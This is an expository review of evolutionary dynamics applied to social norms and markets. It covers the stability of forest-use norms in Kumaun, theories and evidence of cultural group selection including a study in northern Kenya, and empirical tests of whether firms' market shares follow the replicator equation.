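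The cooperative states are stable but not asymptotically stable. After the mix of cooperators and enforcers shifts, nothing restores it, and each arrival of defectors shifts it towards cooperators, because punishing defectors lowers the enforcers' payoff but not the cooperators'. Suppose a village starts with half cooperators and half enforcers, and defectors repeatedly replace a random 10% of the villagers. The first four times, the defectors die out, but the enforcers' share falls from 50% to about 47%, 43%, 38% and then 28%. The fifth time, the defectors take over, though an observer who had seen the first four incursions fail would probably have expected the fifth to fail too.

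This weakness depends on who the newcomers are. If only defectors keep arriving, the norm eventually collapses. If all three types keep arriving, new enforcers can replace those lost as fast as their numbers decline. In a numerical example, Sethi and Somanathan replace between 0.5% and 5% of the population at a constant rate with newcomers who are equally likely to be of any type. Instead of a line of rest points, the model then has an asymptotically stable state with about 56% cooperators, 44% enforcers and fewer than 1% defectors.

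According to Sethi and Somanathan, the main results hold for every monotone dynamic that satisfies some regularity conditions, not just the replicator equation. The enforcers' threshold is the share at which defectors earn as much as everyone else, so it depends only on the ranking of payoffs. But the number of defectors that a village can absorb depends on the dynamic, because the defectors have to disappear before the enforcers decline too far.

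A norm can also collapse because overuse becomes more profitable. If a higher timber price doubles the gain from overuse in the example, the threshold share of enforcers rises from 25% to 50%. A village with 40% enforcers then loses its norm as soon as a few defectors appear. The norm does not return when the price falls again, because the all-defector state is stable at either price. If the forest cannot regrow below some minimum size, it may be gone before the price falls.

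Sethi and Somanathan apply the model to the forests of Kumaun and Garhwal in northern India. Before the British conquest of 1815, nearly every forest belonged by custom to a particular village, and norms limited its use. The colonial government took over large areas between 1911 and 1917, which led to protests and huge fires. In 1925 it opened the less valuable oak forests to all residents of Kumaun. People could now cut wood in other villages' forests without fear of local sanctions, and rapid deforestation followed within five years. This fits a fall in $\delta$, the damage that punishment does. But it is weak evidence for this particular model, because the government abolished the villages' boundaries at the same time, which alone would have encouraged overuse.

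In other models of sanctions, people who keep a norm and people who break it can coexist. Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin (2015) model a shared resource with social stigma for those who take too much, and find that both types persist across large ranges of parameters.

### Selection among groups at different equilibria

Two villages with identical forests can settle at different stable states. The villages in this model do not compete, but if they did, selection between groups could act on these differences. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have built a theory of cultural group selection on this idea. When most people follow a norm, and punishment or loss of reputation leaves those who break it worse off, individual advantage maintains the norm. Selection between groups then only has to favour some stable norms over others, as in the Stag Hunt, where any amount of competition between groups is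 enough. The theory does not require anyone to sacrifice their own interests, and it would work equally well for harmful norms if they helped a group to win.

In Boyd and Richerson's 1990 model, groups occasionally go extinct, which can simply mean that their members scatter, and other groups replace them. The norm that makes groups least likely to go extinct, or most likely to found new ones, can spread even if groups are large and exchange many members. This requires most founders of a new group to come from the same old group, since mixing founders would reduce the differences between groups. Successful behaviour also has to spread within groups quickly compared with migration between them.

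Norms that benefit a group can spread without any group disappearing if people imitate successful neighbours. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson (2002) start from a model of imitation that yields the replicator equation in an isolated population, then let people copy members of other groups too.

The Stag Hunt shows how this can tip a group. Hare hunters earn 1, and stag hunters earn three times the share $y$ of stag hunters in their own group. Consider a group of hare hunters whose neighbours all hunt stag and earn 3. Members copy people who earn more than they do, at a rate proportional to the difference, and a fraction $m$ of the people they look at are neighbours. The share of stag hunters then changes at the rate

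$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (1-y)\bigl[(1-m)\,y(3y-1) + 2m\bigr].$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of imitation inside the group, which lowers the share of stag hunters while that share is below one third. It is most negative at $y = 1/6$, where it equals $-(1-m)/12$. The second term is the effect of the neighbours' success. It is always larger than $(1-m)/12$ if $m$ exceeds $1/25$, so the whole group switches to stag if more than 4% of the people its members look at are neighbours. Hare hunting doesn't spread to a stag-hunting group in this way, because stag hunters who look at a hare-hunting group see people who earn less.

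The size of the neighbours' lead matters a great deal. If hare hunters earned 2 instead of 1, $m$ would have to exceed 25%, because the neighbours' lead would be smaller and the group would need a larger share of stag hunters to tip towards stag hunting.

In such a process, the share of groups with the better norm need not follow the replicator equation. If groups live around a lake and learn only from the groups next to them, only groups at the edge of the stag-hunting region can switch to stag hunting. The number of stag-hunting groups therefore grows by roughly the same amount in each period, whereas under the replicator equation it would grow exponentially at first. Boyd and Richerson point out that imitation lets one group combine useful norms that arose in separate places. The replicator equation doesn't allow for this, because each type copies itself whole.

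The third route is migration. In Boyd and Richerson's 2009 model, people tend to move to societies where life is better and adopt the local norms once they arrive. If newcomers adapt quickly enough for societies to stay different, the norms that make a society attractive become the most common, but they never eliminate the others, because some people keep moving to the worse-off societies. For example, if 3% of the people in a poor society move to a rich one each year and 1% of those in the rich one move the other way, the flows are equal when the rich society has 75% of the population. Both societies then keep their shares although one is better off, which is impossible at a rest point of a monotone selection dynamic.

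It is often hard to establish which of these routes operated in a particular case. In Bali, groups of rice farmers share irrigation water and coordinate their planting. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* describes it as plausible that farmers moved to groups with better harvests, but reports little evidence that they did, partly because property rights may have made it hard to move to new land.

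### Can differences survive contact?

All three versions need groups to stay different while people and ideas move between them. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, simulate 500 groups of 100 people with two norms, each of which earns its followers more than the other when most of the group follows it. Half of the groups start with one norm and half with the other, so relatedness, the extent to which a person's norm predicts those of others in the group, starts at 1. People take 2% of their role models from other groups. If they respond only weakly to differences in payoff, this mixing makes the groups more alike, and relatedness falls to about 0.2. If they respond strongly, relatedness settles at about 0.8 and most groups keep a clear majority for one norm.

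The simulation was a reply to Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and their colleagues, who had found that cultural transmission can make it harder for altruism to evolve. According to Boyd and colleagues, those models assume that people adapt slowly compared with the flow of ideas between groups, or that groups mix completely in every generation. In Lehmann and Feldman's main model, helping also puts people at a disadvantage in every group, so local imitation always makes it less common. Both results can be correct, because they are about different kinds of behaviour. Which one describes human societies depends on how fast norms change and how often sanctions make them self-sustaining.

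*Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (2018) supports the idea that copying successful people can protect a norm. In its model, people punish defectors, so cooperation earns more than defection once it is common enough. When people have a strong tendency to copy those who earn more, migrants take up cooperation and it survives. When the penalty for defecting is lower, cooperation has to be more common before it earns more, and this copying more often favours defectors.

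But copying successful people from other groups may not be a good strategy. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (2025) models societies in which a trait useful in one group may be wrong for another. When groups differ a lot, copying successful people is an advantage only for those who learn mainly from their own group. Such learning would help groups stay different, but it would also slow the imitation of successful neighbours that the 2002 model relies on.

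### How often do groups disappear?

If norms spread because groups disappear, the rate of disappearance limits how fast the norms can spread. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated this rate from early ethnographers' reports on New Guinea, where small groups often fought one another. In the five regions with enough data, between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared per 25-year generation. A group usually disappeared after a decisive defeat, when its surviving members took refuge with friends and relatives elsewhere.

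Soltis and colleagues concluded that a beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. The replicator equation gives a similar answer. Suppose that 10% of the groups without the trait disappear in each generation, groups with it never do, and the surviving groups fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the trait to groups without it then grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ per generation, so the trait takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years, to spread from 10% to 90% of groups. If 20% disappear, it takes about 490 years.

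These figures are optimistic, because a real norm would only reduce the risk of defeat. Extinction may thus be fast enough to explain changes over several thousand years, such as the growth of large states, but it cannot explain why an institution spread within a century. Imitation or migration is a better candidate for explaining such rapid spread.

### Culture, genes and cooperation in Kenya

Researchers measure how different groups are with a number called $F_{ST}$, the fraction of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. For two groups of equal size in which fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the members accept a norm, with average $\bar p$, it is

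$$F_{ST} = \frac{(p_1 - p_2)^2}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

If 70% of one group and 30% of the other accept the norm, $F_{ST}$ is 0.16. In large groups, $F_{ST}$ is close to the assortment $r$ in Hamilton's rule.

Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath used this measure in 2009 to compare neighbouring countries. It averaged about 0.08 for answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and beliefs, and about 0.005 for genes. By Hamilton's rule with fixed costs and benefits, a behaviour that costs an individual 1 unit would have to give other members of the group more than 12.5 units to spread by culture and more than 200 to spread by genes. The comparison makes cultural selection between groups much more plausible than genetic selection between them, but does not show that it has happened.

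One prediction of the theory is that, if selection acts between culturally distinct groups, people should have norms of helping those who are culturally similar, including strangers. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested this among four peoples in northern Kenya: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. These peoples herd animals on neighbouring land, compete for pasture and water, and often raid one another's cattle.

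The researchers asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, which covered raiding, crime, family life, mutual help and customs that mark group membership. Nearly all of them also judged 16 short stories in which someone helps or harms a stranger, or declines to. Depending on the participant, the stranger belonged to the same clan, to another clan or to another people. (Some Turkana heard about strangers from the same or another territory, and some Rendille about Samburu.)

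Cultural $F_{ST}$ ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between groups within one people and from 0.087 to 0.215 between different peoples. Participants were less likely to approve of cooperation with culturally more distant groups. In the fitted model, the probability of approval nearly halves when $F_{ST}$ rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect. Handley and Mathew interpret this as a sign of competition between groups, because raids bring in livestock and land.

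In the study, cooperation was correlated with cultural similarity, but other processes could also produce this pattern. A participant's value of $F_{ST}$ depended largely on whether the stranger came from the same ethnic group, so any tendency to favour one's own group would give a similar result. Cultural difference was also strongly correlated with geographic distance (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that the correlation with distance was weaker for raiding norms (0.63), the strongest predictor of cooperation.

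One exception suggests that people sometimes choose their norms deliberately. The Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with other Rendille clans, although they are culturally closer to those clans. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on good relations with the Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have shaped this norm in their discussions.

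### Competition between firms and trust

Handley and Mathew regard a 2018 study of firms by Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele as the most direct earlier support for cultural group selection. People who worked in more competitive industries reported more trust in others. Trust also rose among people in states where competition increased and among workers who moved to more competitive industries. In a laboratory experiment, participants trusted others more when their groups faced stronger competition.

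The experiment and the comparisons over time make it more likely that competition causes trust, rather than that trusting people choose competitive industries. But an effect that appears when one person changes jobs, or within a laboratory session, does not require any firm or group to be replaced. Workers may instead learn that cooperating benefits them when their employer could fail. Showing selection between firms would require evidence that firms with more trust survive, grow or attract imitators, and that they keep their level of trust in the meantime.

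### The critics' case

In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) accepts that larger and better organised societies have often displaced smaller ones, for example when farmers replaced hunter-gatherers. The dispute is about what keeps groups different and why their members cooperate. Smith finds that researchers use the name "cultural group selection" for several theories. In early versions, people conform to the majority even when it harms them. In later ones, punishment and reputation make it worthwhile to follow the norm. In others, competition between groups maintains institutions that would otherwise decay, but the mechanism is left open. Only the versions with punishment fit selection among stable equilibria. Those that leave the mechanism open are closer to the two-level equation, in which cooperation survives only as long as groups compete.

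The evidence for conformity is weak. In the experiments that Smith reviews, people adapt how they learn to the situation, and when they copy others in games about cooperation, they mostly copy those who earn the most. This often reduces cooperation, because the highest earners tend to be the most selfish. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) discusses a further problem, which is that even a slight inclination towards one behaviour for other reasons tends to override conformity and make groups alike, unless conformity is strong. These findings count against the early versions, but they are less of a problem for norms backed by punishment, because selfish behaviour then no longer earns the most.

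People may also adjust to their circumstances without learning from others. They cooperate more when they expect to meet again, for instance, and their views on sharing vary with how much luck matters in getting food. Two societies in different environments could therefore differ in how much they cooperate even if neither had inherited a norm. Smith argues that this could explain differences that others attribute to culture.

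Handley and Mathew answer by pointing to the persistence of cattle raiding. In one part of Turkana, raids account for 20% of all male deaths. Herders are well aware of the harm, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet the norm still encourages raids on other peoples while forbidding them among nearly a million Turkana. If people chose the norms that benefited them, one would expect peace to extend further. But everyone may prefer peace without any side being able to trust the others to keep it. That would be a bad equilibrium between groups, and it could persist without selection.

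Inheritance is also a difficulty, because the norms people state can differ from what they do. The Mukogodo in Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters. Selection can act only on behaviour, so a society that passes on its stated norms faithfully may still not pass on whatever made it successful. This also limits what one can conclude from the Kenyan study, which recorded judgements about stories. In other cases norms and behaviour agree closely, as with food sharing among the Samburu.

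Finally, societies overlap in their norms. Even among the four Kenyan peoples, at least 78% of the variation in norms is within groups. If societies were types in the strict sense, whose members all shared a norm that other societies lacked, that figure would be zero. But the figure is an average over 49 norms. Nearly everyone in a group may agree on a few of them, and those few may determine the outcome of conflicts. The equation is therefore easier to defend for a single, well-enforced norm than for whole societies.

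Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, objects that Boyd and Richerson introduce their theory by dividing selection into a part between groups and a part within them, but never carry out the division in their models. The objection matters most for the imitation of neighbours. Every switch in the Stag Hunt example is an individual's decision to copy someone who earns more, so the whole process can be described without mentioning selection between groups. Describing it with or without selection between groups gives the same prediction about which norm spreads. Groups are still essential to the explanation, because stag hunters earn more only because they live among other stag hunters.

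### Group selection in economics

van den Bergh and Gowdy (2009), in *A Group Selection Perspective on Economic Behavior, Institutions and Organizations*, argue that economists should make more use of these ideas. Standard theories build up from individuals who care only about themselves, and usually treat even a firm as if it were a single person. They therefore miss how groups change their members' behaviour, and how conflicts, mergers and takeovers change the mix of groups. Economists also tend to explain new institutions as deliberate choices. Friedrich Hayek was an exception, arguing that customs and laws generally survive if they help the groups that follow them to survive and expand.

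Van den Bergh and Gowdy's practical argument is that standard policies against the overuse of shared resources rest on the assumption that people are purely selfish, and so may fail where group norms influence behaviour. Kumaun is an example of the damage a government can do by overlooking such norms. This is a good reason to include norms in economic models, but it is not by itself a reason to include selection between groups, because Sethi and Somanathan's model explains the norm's collapse there with a single community.

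The case for group selection is stronger when groups with different rules replace or imitate one another. But van den Bergh and Gowdy acknowledge that researchers use the term "group selection" to mean different things and have not agreed on a single theory. They use it to mean that groups survive and reproduce at different rates, which is also the meaning closest to the replicator equation. Under that definition, firms are a more promising example than societies, because there are many more of them and they fail, grow and take one another over within a few years.

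## Do market shares follow the replicator equation?

Firms are easier to study than societies because company accounts record their sales, costs and profits every year. Let each firm be a type, and let $x_i$ be its share of the market's total output. If we define a firm's fitness as the growth rate of its output, market shares satisfy the replicator equation by definition, and no data could contradict it. The equation becomes a testable theory only if we also assume that something we can measure separately, such as a firm's costs or productivity, determines how fast the firm grows.

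### Metcalfe's model

Metcalfe's *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (1994) introduced the version that economists usually test. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, derive it from the way firms pay for growth. All firms sell the same good at the same price $p$, and firm $i$ produces each unit at cost $c_i$. Each firm invests the same fraction of its profit in new capacity, and cuts capacity if it makes a loss, so its output grows at the rate $\alpha(p - c_i)$. The number $\alpha$ is the extra growth that one more euro of profit per unit pays for. With $\alpha(p - c_i)$ as fitness and $\bar c$ for the average cost weighted by market share, the replicator equation becomes

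$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \alpha\,x_i\,(\bar c - c_i).$$

A firm gains share if its cost is below average. The price has dropped out because it is the same for everyone.

If each firm's cost is fixed, the average cost changes only because the shares do:

$$\frac{d\bar c}{dt} = \sum_i c_i\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \alpha \sum_i x_i\,c_i\,(\bar c - c_i) = -\alpha \operatorname{Var}(c).$$

Average cost therefore falls at a rate proportional to the share-weighted variance of costs, even though no firm reduces its own cost. This is the market version of a principle that Ronald Fisher formulated for natural selection.

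Suppose three firms have unit costs of €8, €9 and €10 and start with 20%, 30% and 50% of the market, and let $\alpha = 0.05$ a year. The average cost is €9.30 and the variance is 0.61, so the average initially falls by about 3 cents a year.

| Year | Firm with cost €8 | Firm with cost €9 | Firm with cost €10 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% | €9.30 |
| 10 | 35% | 32% | 33% | €8.97 |
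| 20 | 53% | 29% | 18% | €8.65 |
| 40 | 80% | 16% | 4% | €8.24 |

The middle firm's cost stays at €9. It gains share for the first nine years, while the average cost is above €9, and loses share once the average falls below €9.

### When several firms survive

If firms' costs stay fixed, the firm with the lowest costs takes the whole market. If investment rose with profit in some other way, the dynamic would still be monotone and the rest points would be the same.

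Several firms can survive if unit costs rise with market share, for example because a large firm has to recruit workers from further away. Let firm $i$'s unit cost be $k_i + 5x_i$, with $k_i$ equal to €8, €9 and €10. As with firms in separate niches, the interior equilibrium is stable. The shares settle at 53%, 33% and 13%, where every firm has a unit cost of €10.67. Production would be cheapest with shares of 43%, 33% and 23%, at an average of €10.57 per unit, but selection doesn't lead there because it equalises the firms' average costs rather than their costs of producing one more unit.

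If costs fall with market share, an interior equilibrium may still exist, but any shift away from it reinforces itself. Take two firms with costs $8 - 5x$ and $10 - 5(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of the first. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha\,x(1-x)(10x - 3).$$

At $x = 0.3$ both firms have costs of €6.50 a unit. The first firm takes over if its share starts above that level, and the second takes over if it starts below. A newcomer with the better technology therefore loses to the established firm unless it starts with more than 30% of the market. If full scale saved less than €2 a unit instead of €5, the newcomer would win from any starting share.

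Firms can also become cheaper over time. If every firm's cost falls by the same percentage each year, the gaps between them shrink too, and selection may fade before it has finished. Over an unlimited period, the logarithm of the ratio $x_i/x_j$ changes by a total of only

$$\frac{\alpha\,(c_j - c_i)}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate of cost reduction and the costs are those at the start. In the three-firm example with $\gamma = 5\%$ a year, shares approach 53%, 29% and 18%, which are the shares that fixed costs produce after 20 years. All three firms survive, but nothing would restore these shares after a disturbance. The result also requires $\alpha$ to stay constant. If new capacity became 5% cheaper each year as well, a given profit would pay for more and more growth, and the cheapest firm would take over after all.

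Mazzucato, in *A computational model of economies of scale and market share instability*, lets the rate of cost reduction depend on market share. When larger firms cut costs more slowly, market shares in the simulations become unstable and can end at several different equilibria. The leader's cost advantage shrinks while it is ahead, so a follower can overtake it on cost and then in market share. The new leader then cuts costs more slowly. If costs themselves rise with market share, the market instead moves towards one fixed mix of shares.

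### Setting prices for customers who adjust gradually

In Metcalfe's model firms take the price as given. Hummel and McAfee, in *Evolutionary Consumers Imply Monopolies Exit*, instead apply the replicator equation to customers and let a single firm choose its price. The types are now buying and not buying. If the product is worth $v$ to every customer and a fraction $x$ of them buy it, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu\,(v-p)\,x(1-x),$$

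where $\mu$ measures how fast customers respond. A price below $v$ attracts customers, and a price above $v$ earns more today but drives them away.

Winning customers therefore works like an investment. To raise the share of buyers from near zero to $x$, the firm has to give up a total of $-\ln(1-x)/\mu$ in discounts, whatever path the price takes. At an interest rate of $r$, the best share maximises the yearly margin minus the interest on those discounts,

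$$(v-c)\,x + \frac{r}{\mu}\ln(1-x), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x^* = 1 - \frac{r}{\mu(v-c)}$$

if that number is positive. With a value of €10, a unit cost of €6 and $r = \mu = 0.05$, the firm wants 75% of customers. If it starts with 50%, it gives the product away for about 2.2 years and then charges €10 forever, which keeps the share of buyers at 75%. Patient firms and firms whose customers respond quickly aim for larger shares.

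The outcome changes if customers value the product differently. The odds that a customer with value $v$ buys, relative to the odds for one with value $u$, grow at the rate $\mu(v-u)$ at any price, so eventually the buyers are almost exactly the customers whose value is above some cutoff. When nearly all customers with a given value buy, the factor $x(1-x)$ makes them leave very slowly even if they are badly overcharged, so the firm profits from charging the highest price it can. Those customers eventually leave, and Hummel and McAfee prove that the firm's sales go to zero when values vary continuously.

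In Hummel and McAfee's simulations, more than 99% of customers buy at the start. The firm's share falls below 10% within 45 years if the interest rate is 20%, but is still 10% after 450 years if the rate is 2%. They conclude that the replicator equation describes customers poorly in the long run, because real customers would not react so slowly when nearly everyone buys. They also prove that the firm stays in business if customers' responses do not fade as its share nears 0% or 100% and some customers value the product at more than it costs to make.

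### From productivity to profit to growth

In Metcalfe's model, lower costs bring higher profits, and higher profits bring faster growth. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, tested both links on manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. They measured productivity as value added per employee and growth as the change in sales. Within each narrow industry, they estimated how one variable moved with another, with a separate constant for each firm.

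| Link | Variance explained in Italy | Variance explained in France |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity to profit margin | 35% | 42% |
| Profit margin to sales growth | 10% | 7% |
| Productivity to sales growth | 12% | 13% |

These figures are averages over industries. Bottazzi and colleagues describe the last two links as even weaker, at around 5% or less, but they get this by multiplying each figure in the table by the share of variance that the whole model explains. By their own formula, the figures are already shares of the total variance in growth. Either way, more productive firms earn more, but higher earnings are a weak predictor of which firms will grow.

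Coad (2007), in *Testing the principle of `growth of the fitter'*, studied profits and later growth among 9,721 French manufacturing firms between 1996 and 2002. Because profits and growth may each cause the other, Coad used a method that relies on earlier values of the variables to separate the two effects. Past profits had a positive effect on the growth of sales and employment but a negative effect on the growth of value added. Bottazzi and colleagues summarise these mixed results as no robust association. Coad also found that growth had a strong effect on profits.

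*Disentangling the firm growth process*, which follows French manufacturers from 1996 to 2004, also finds that sales growth has a large effect on profit growth. But its method assumes that, within a year, employment growth comes first, then sales growth, then profit growth, so it cannot by itself establish that order.

### Productivity levels and productivity changes

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. They related each firm's sales growth to its productivity in the same year and the year before, and to its average productivity. In the median industry, these productivity measures together explained 19% of the variance in growth in France, 18% in Germany, 14% in Britain and 15% in the United States.

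Almost all of this came from *changes* in productivity. In the median industry, a firm with 1% higher productivity this year grew about 0.2 percentage points faster, but 1% higher productivity last year reduced growth by about the same amount. A firm that becomes more productive therefore gains sales in that year, while a firm that has always been twice as productive as its rivals grows no faster than they do. In Metcalfe's model, by contrast, a lasting cost advantage should bring faster growth every year.

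Even the 14–19% may overstate selection. A sudden rise in demand raises a firm's sales and its value added per worker in the same year, even if no rival lost customers for being less efficient. Dosi and colleagues expect omitted factors and reverse causation to bias their estimates upwards. They also find no sign that selection is stronger in Britain and the United States than in France and Germany, although one might expect stronger selection in more market-oriented economies.

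### Three explanations for the weak link

The explanations below are compatible with one another, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Selection is slow | Firms with lastingly higher productivity grow slightly faster every year, and the link is clearer over longer periods |
| Productivity is the wrong measure of fitness | The link is stronger in narrow markets and with better measures of what allows a firm to expand |
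| Firms change too much | Industries improve mainly because firms improve, and a firm grows when it improves, whatever its previous level |

Selection can reshape a market over decades even if it explains little of the variance in firms' annual growth. In the three-firm example, the lowest-cost firm goes from 20% to 80% of the market in 40 years, and cost differences give annual growth rates a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Among French firms, the standard deviation of sales growth within an industry is about 20 points. If all other influences on growth were random, selection as strong as in the example would explain only about 4% of the variance in annual growth.

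Random influences should partly cancel out over several years, making a real effect of productivity easier to see. But when Bottazzi and colleagues averaged over four or five years, productivity explained even less of the variance in growth, 3–4%. They gave each firm its own constant, however, which removes the lasting differences between firms that slow selection would act on. Dosi and colleagues left out these constants when they compared two periods of about four years, and productivity explained 10–15%. Since they included productivity from both periods, that figure may again partly reflect changes in productivity.

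Selection among established firms may also be slow. A European Commission document on France cites Bellone and colleagues (2008), who found that markets eliminated mature firms that performed badly for a long time but not those with temporary lapses. The main evidence against slow selection is that Dosi and colleagues found almost no effect of productivity levels in their annual estimates, whereas slow selection predicts a small but steady effect.

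**The wrong measure of fitness.** Dosi and colleagues suggest that their industries contain several markets. Fiat and Ferrari both make cars, but a cheap Fiat does not take customers from Ferrari. Suppose one market has firms with productivities of 40 and 50, and another has firms with 100 and 110. In each market the more productive firm grows by 2% and the other shrinks by 2%. Productivity then explains all the variation in growth within each market, but less than 3% across all four firms. Raising its productivity still helps a firm in its own market, which could explain why changes in productivity predict growth and levels do not.

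Evidence from narrow markets is mixed. Cantner and colleagues describe an earlier study of compact cars in Germany that measured a car's fitness by its quality relative to its price and found clear selection in the expected direction. A study of the Italian steel industry found no convincing evidence of such selection.

Firms also differ in how much they want to grow, but Metcalfe's model gives every firm the same $\alpha$. At a price of €11, the firm with a cost of €8 would grow by 15% a year and the firm with a cost of €10 by 5%. If the cheaper firm invested only a fifth as much of its profit, it would grow by 3% and lose share. Its fitness would then be $\alpha_i(p - c_i)$, which one cannot infer from its costs alone. This would explain why productivity is strongly linked to profit in the data, but profit is only weakly linked to growth.

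A firm's growth can also depend on its business partners. In the model of Cantner and colleagues, each supplier sells to one manufacturer, and only the manufacturers compete for consumers. Suppose one supplier has a cost of €3 and its manufacturer adds €8, while another supplier has a cost of €4 and its manufacturer adds €5. The second chain is cheaper, at €9 against €11, so it gains share and takes the worse supplier with it. The average cost of suppliers changes at the rate

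$$-\alpha \operatorname{Cov}(\text{supplier's cost},\ \text{total cost of its chain}),$$

which is positive here because the worse supplier belongs to the better chain. With equal starting shares and $\alpha = 0.05$, suppliers' average cost rises by 2.5 cents a year. The variance result still holds for the total costs of the chains. An economist who looked only at the suppliers would conclude that selection was working backwards.

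Mundt, Cantner and colleagues (2021), in *Market Selection in Global Value Chains*, tested this idea with data on 56 sectors in 43 countries from 2000 to 2014. They treated whole national sectors, such as Spanish and German pharmaceuticals, as competitors because they had no suitable data on firms. In the median case, a sector's own productivity explained 12% of the variance in its growth, while the productivity of the whole chain, including all direct and indirect suppliers, explained 18%. The improvement is modest, and it is uncertain whether it would also appear among firms. As with the firms that Dosi and colleagues studied, changes in productivity mattered much more than levels.

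**Change inside firms.** An industry's productivity can rise because firms improve or because better firms gain share. With $\pi_i$ for the productivity of firm $i$, and bars for averages over two consecutive years, the change in the industry's productivity is

$$\sum_i \bar x_i\,\Delta\pi_i + \sum_i \bar\pi_i\,\Delta x_i .$$

The first sum is the *within* effect and the second is the *between* effect. In Metcalfe's model with fixed costs, all improvement comes from the between effect. Dosi and colleagues found that the between effect accounted for only 10% of productivity growth in the median French industry, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. The within effect was usually greater among firms with at least 250 employees than among smaller ones. Selection mattered relatively more among the smaller firms, especially in Britain and the United States.

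These percentages depend heavily on how one measures shares. Dosi and colleagues measured them by employment, so a firm that became more productive by cutting staff would lose share even if its sales did not fall. Bottazzi and colleagues used a similar method that also separates the interaction between the two effects. In Italy, the between effect was 41% of productivity growth with employment shares and −30% with sales shares.

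The high between effects in the study of national sectors by Mundt and colleagues also do not show on their own that the more productive countries gained share. The median between effect was 64% of the total change in productivity when measured with a sector's own productivity, and 79% with that of the whole chain. If a sector's worldwide productivity falls because work moves to less productive countries, the between effect and the total change are both negative, so the percentage is positive.

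There is little evidence that improvement inside firms weakens selection by changing their productivity ranking so often that none keeps its lead for long. Bottazzi and colleagues find that differences in productivity persist almost fully from one year to the next, while a firm's growth this year is a poor predictor of its growth next year. The most productive firms therefore stay ahead long enough for selection to favour them, but they do not keep growing faster than the others.

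The second and third explanations both fit the finding that firms grow when they improve, but they lead to different predictions for firms that compete for the same customers. If productivity is a poor measure because industries are too broad, its level should predict growth once the market is narrow enough. If improvement itself brings in customers, the level should still not matter. The compact-car study favours the first prediction, but it covers a single market and measures fitness by quality and price instead of productivity.
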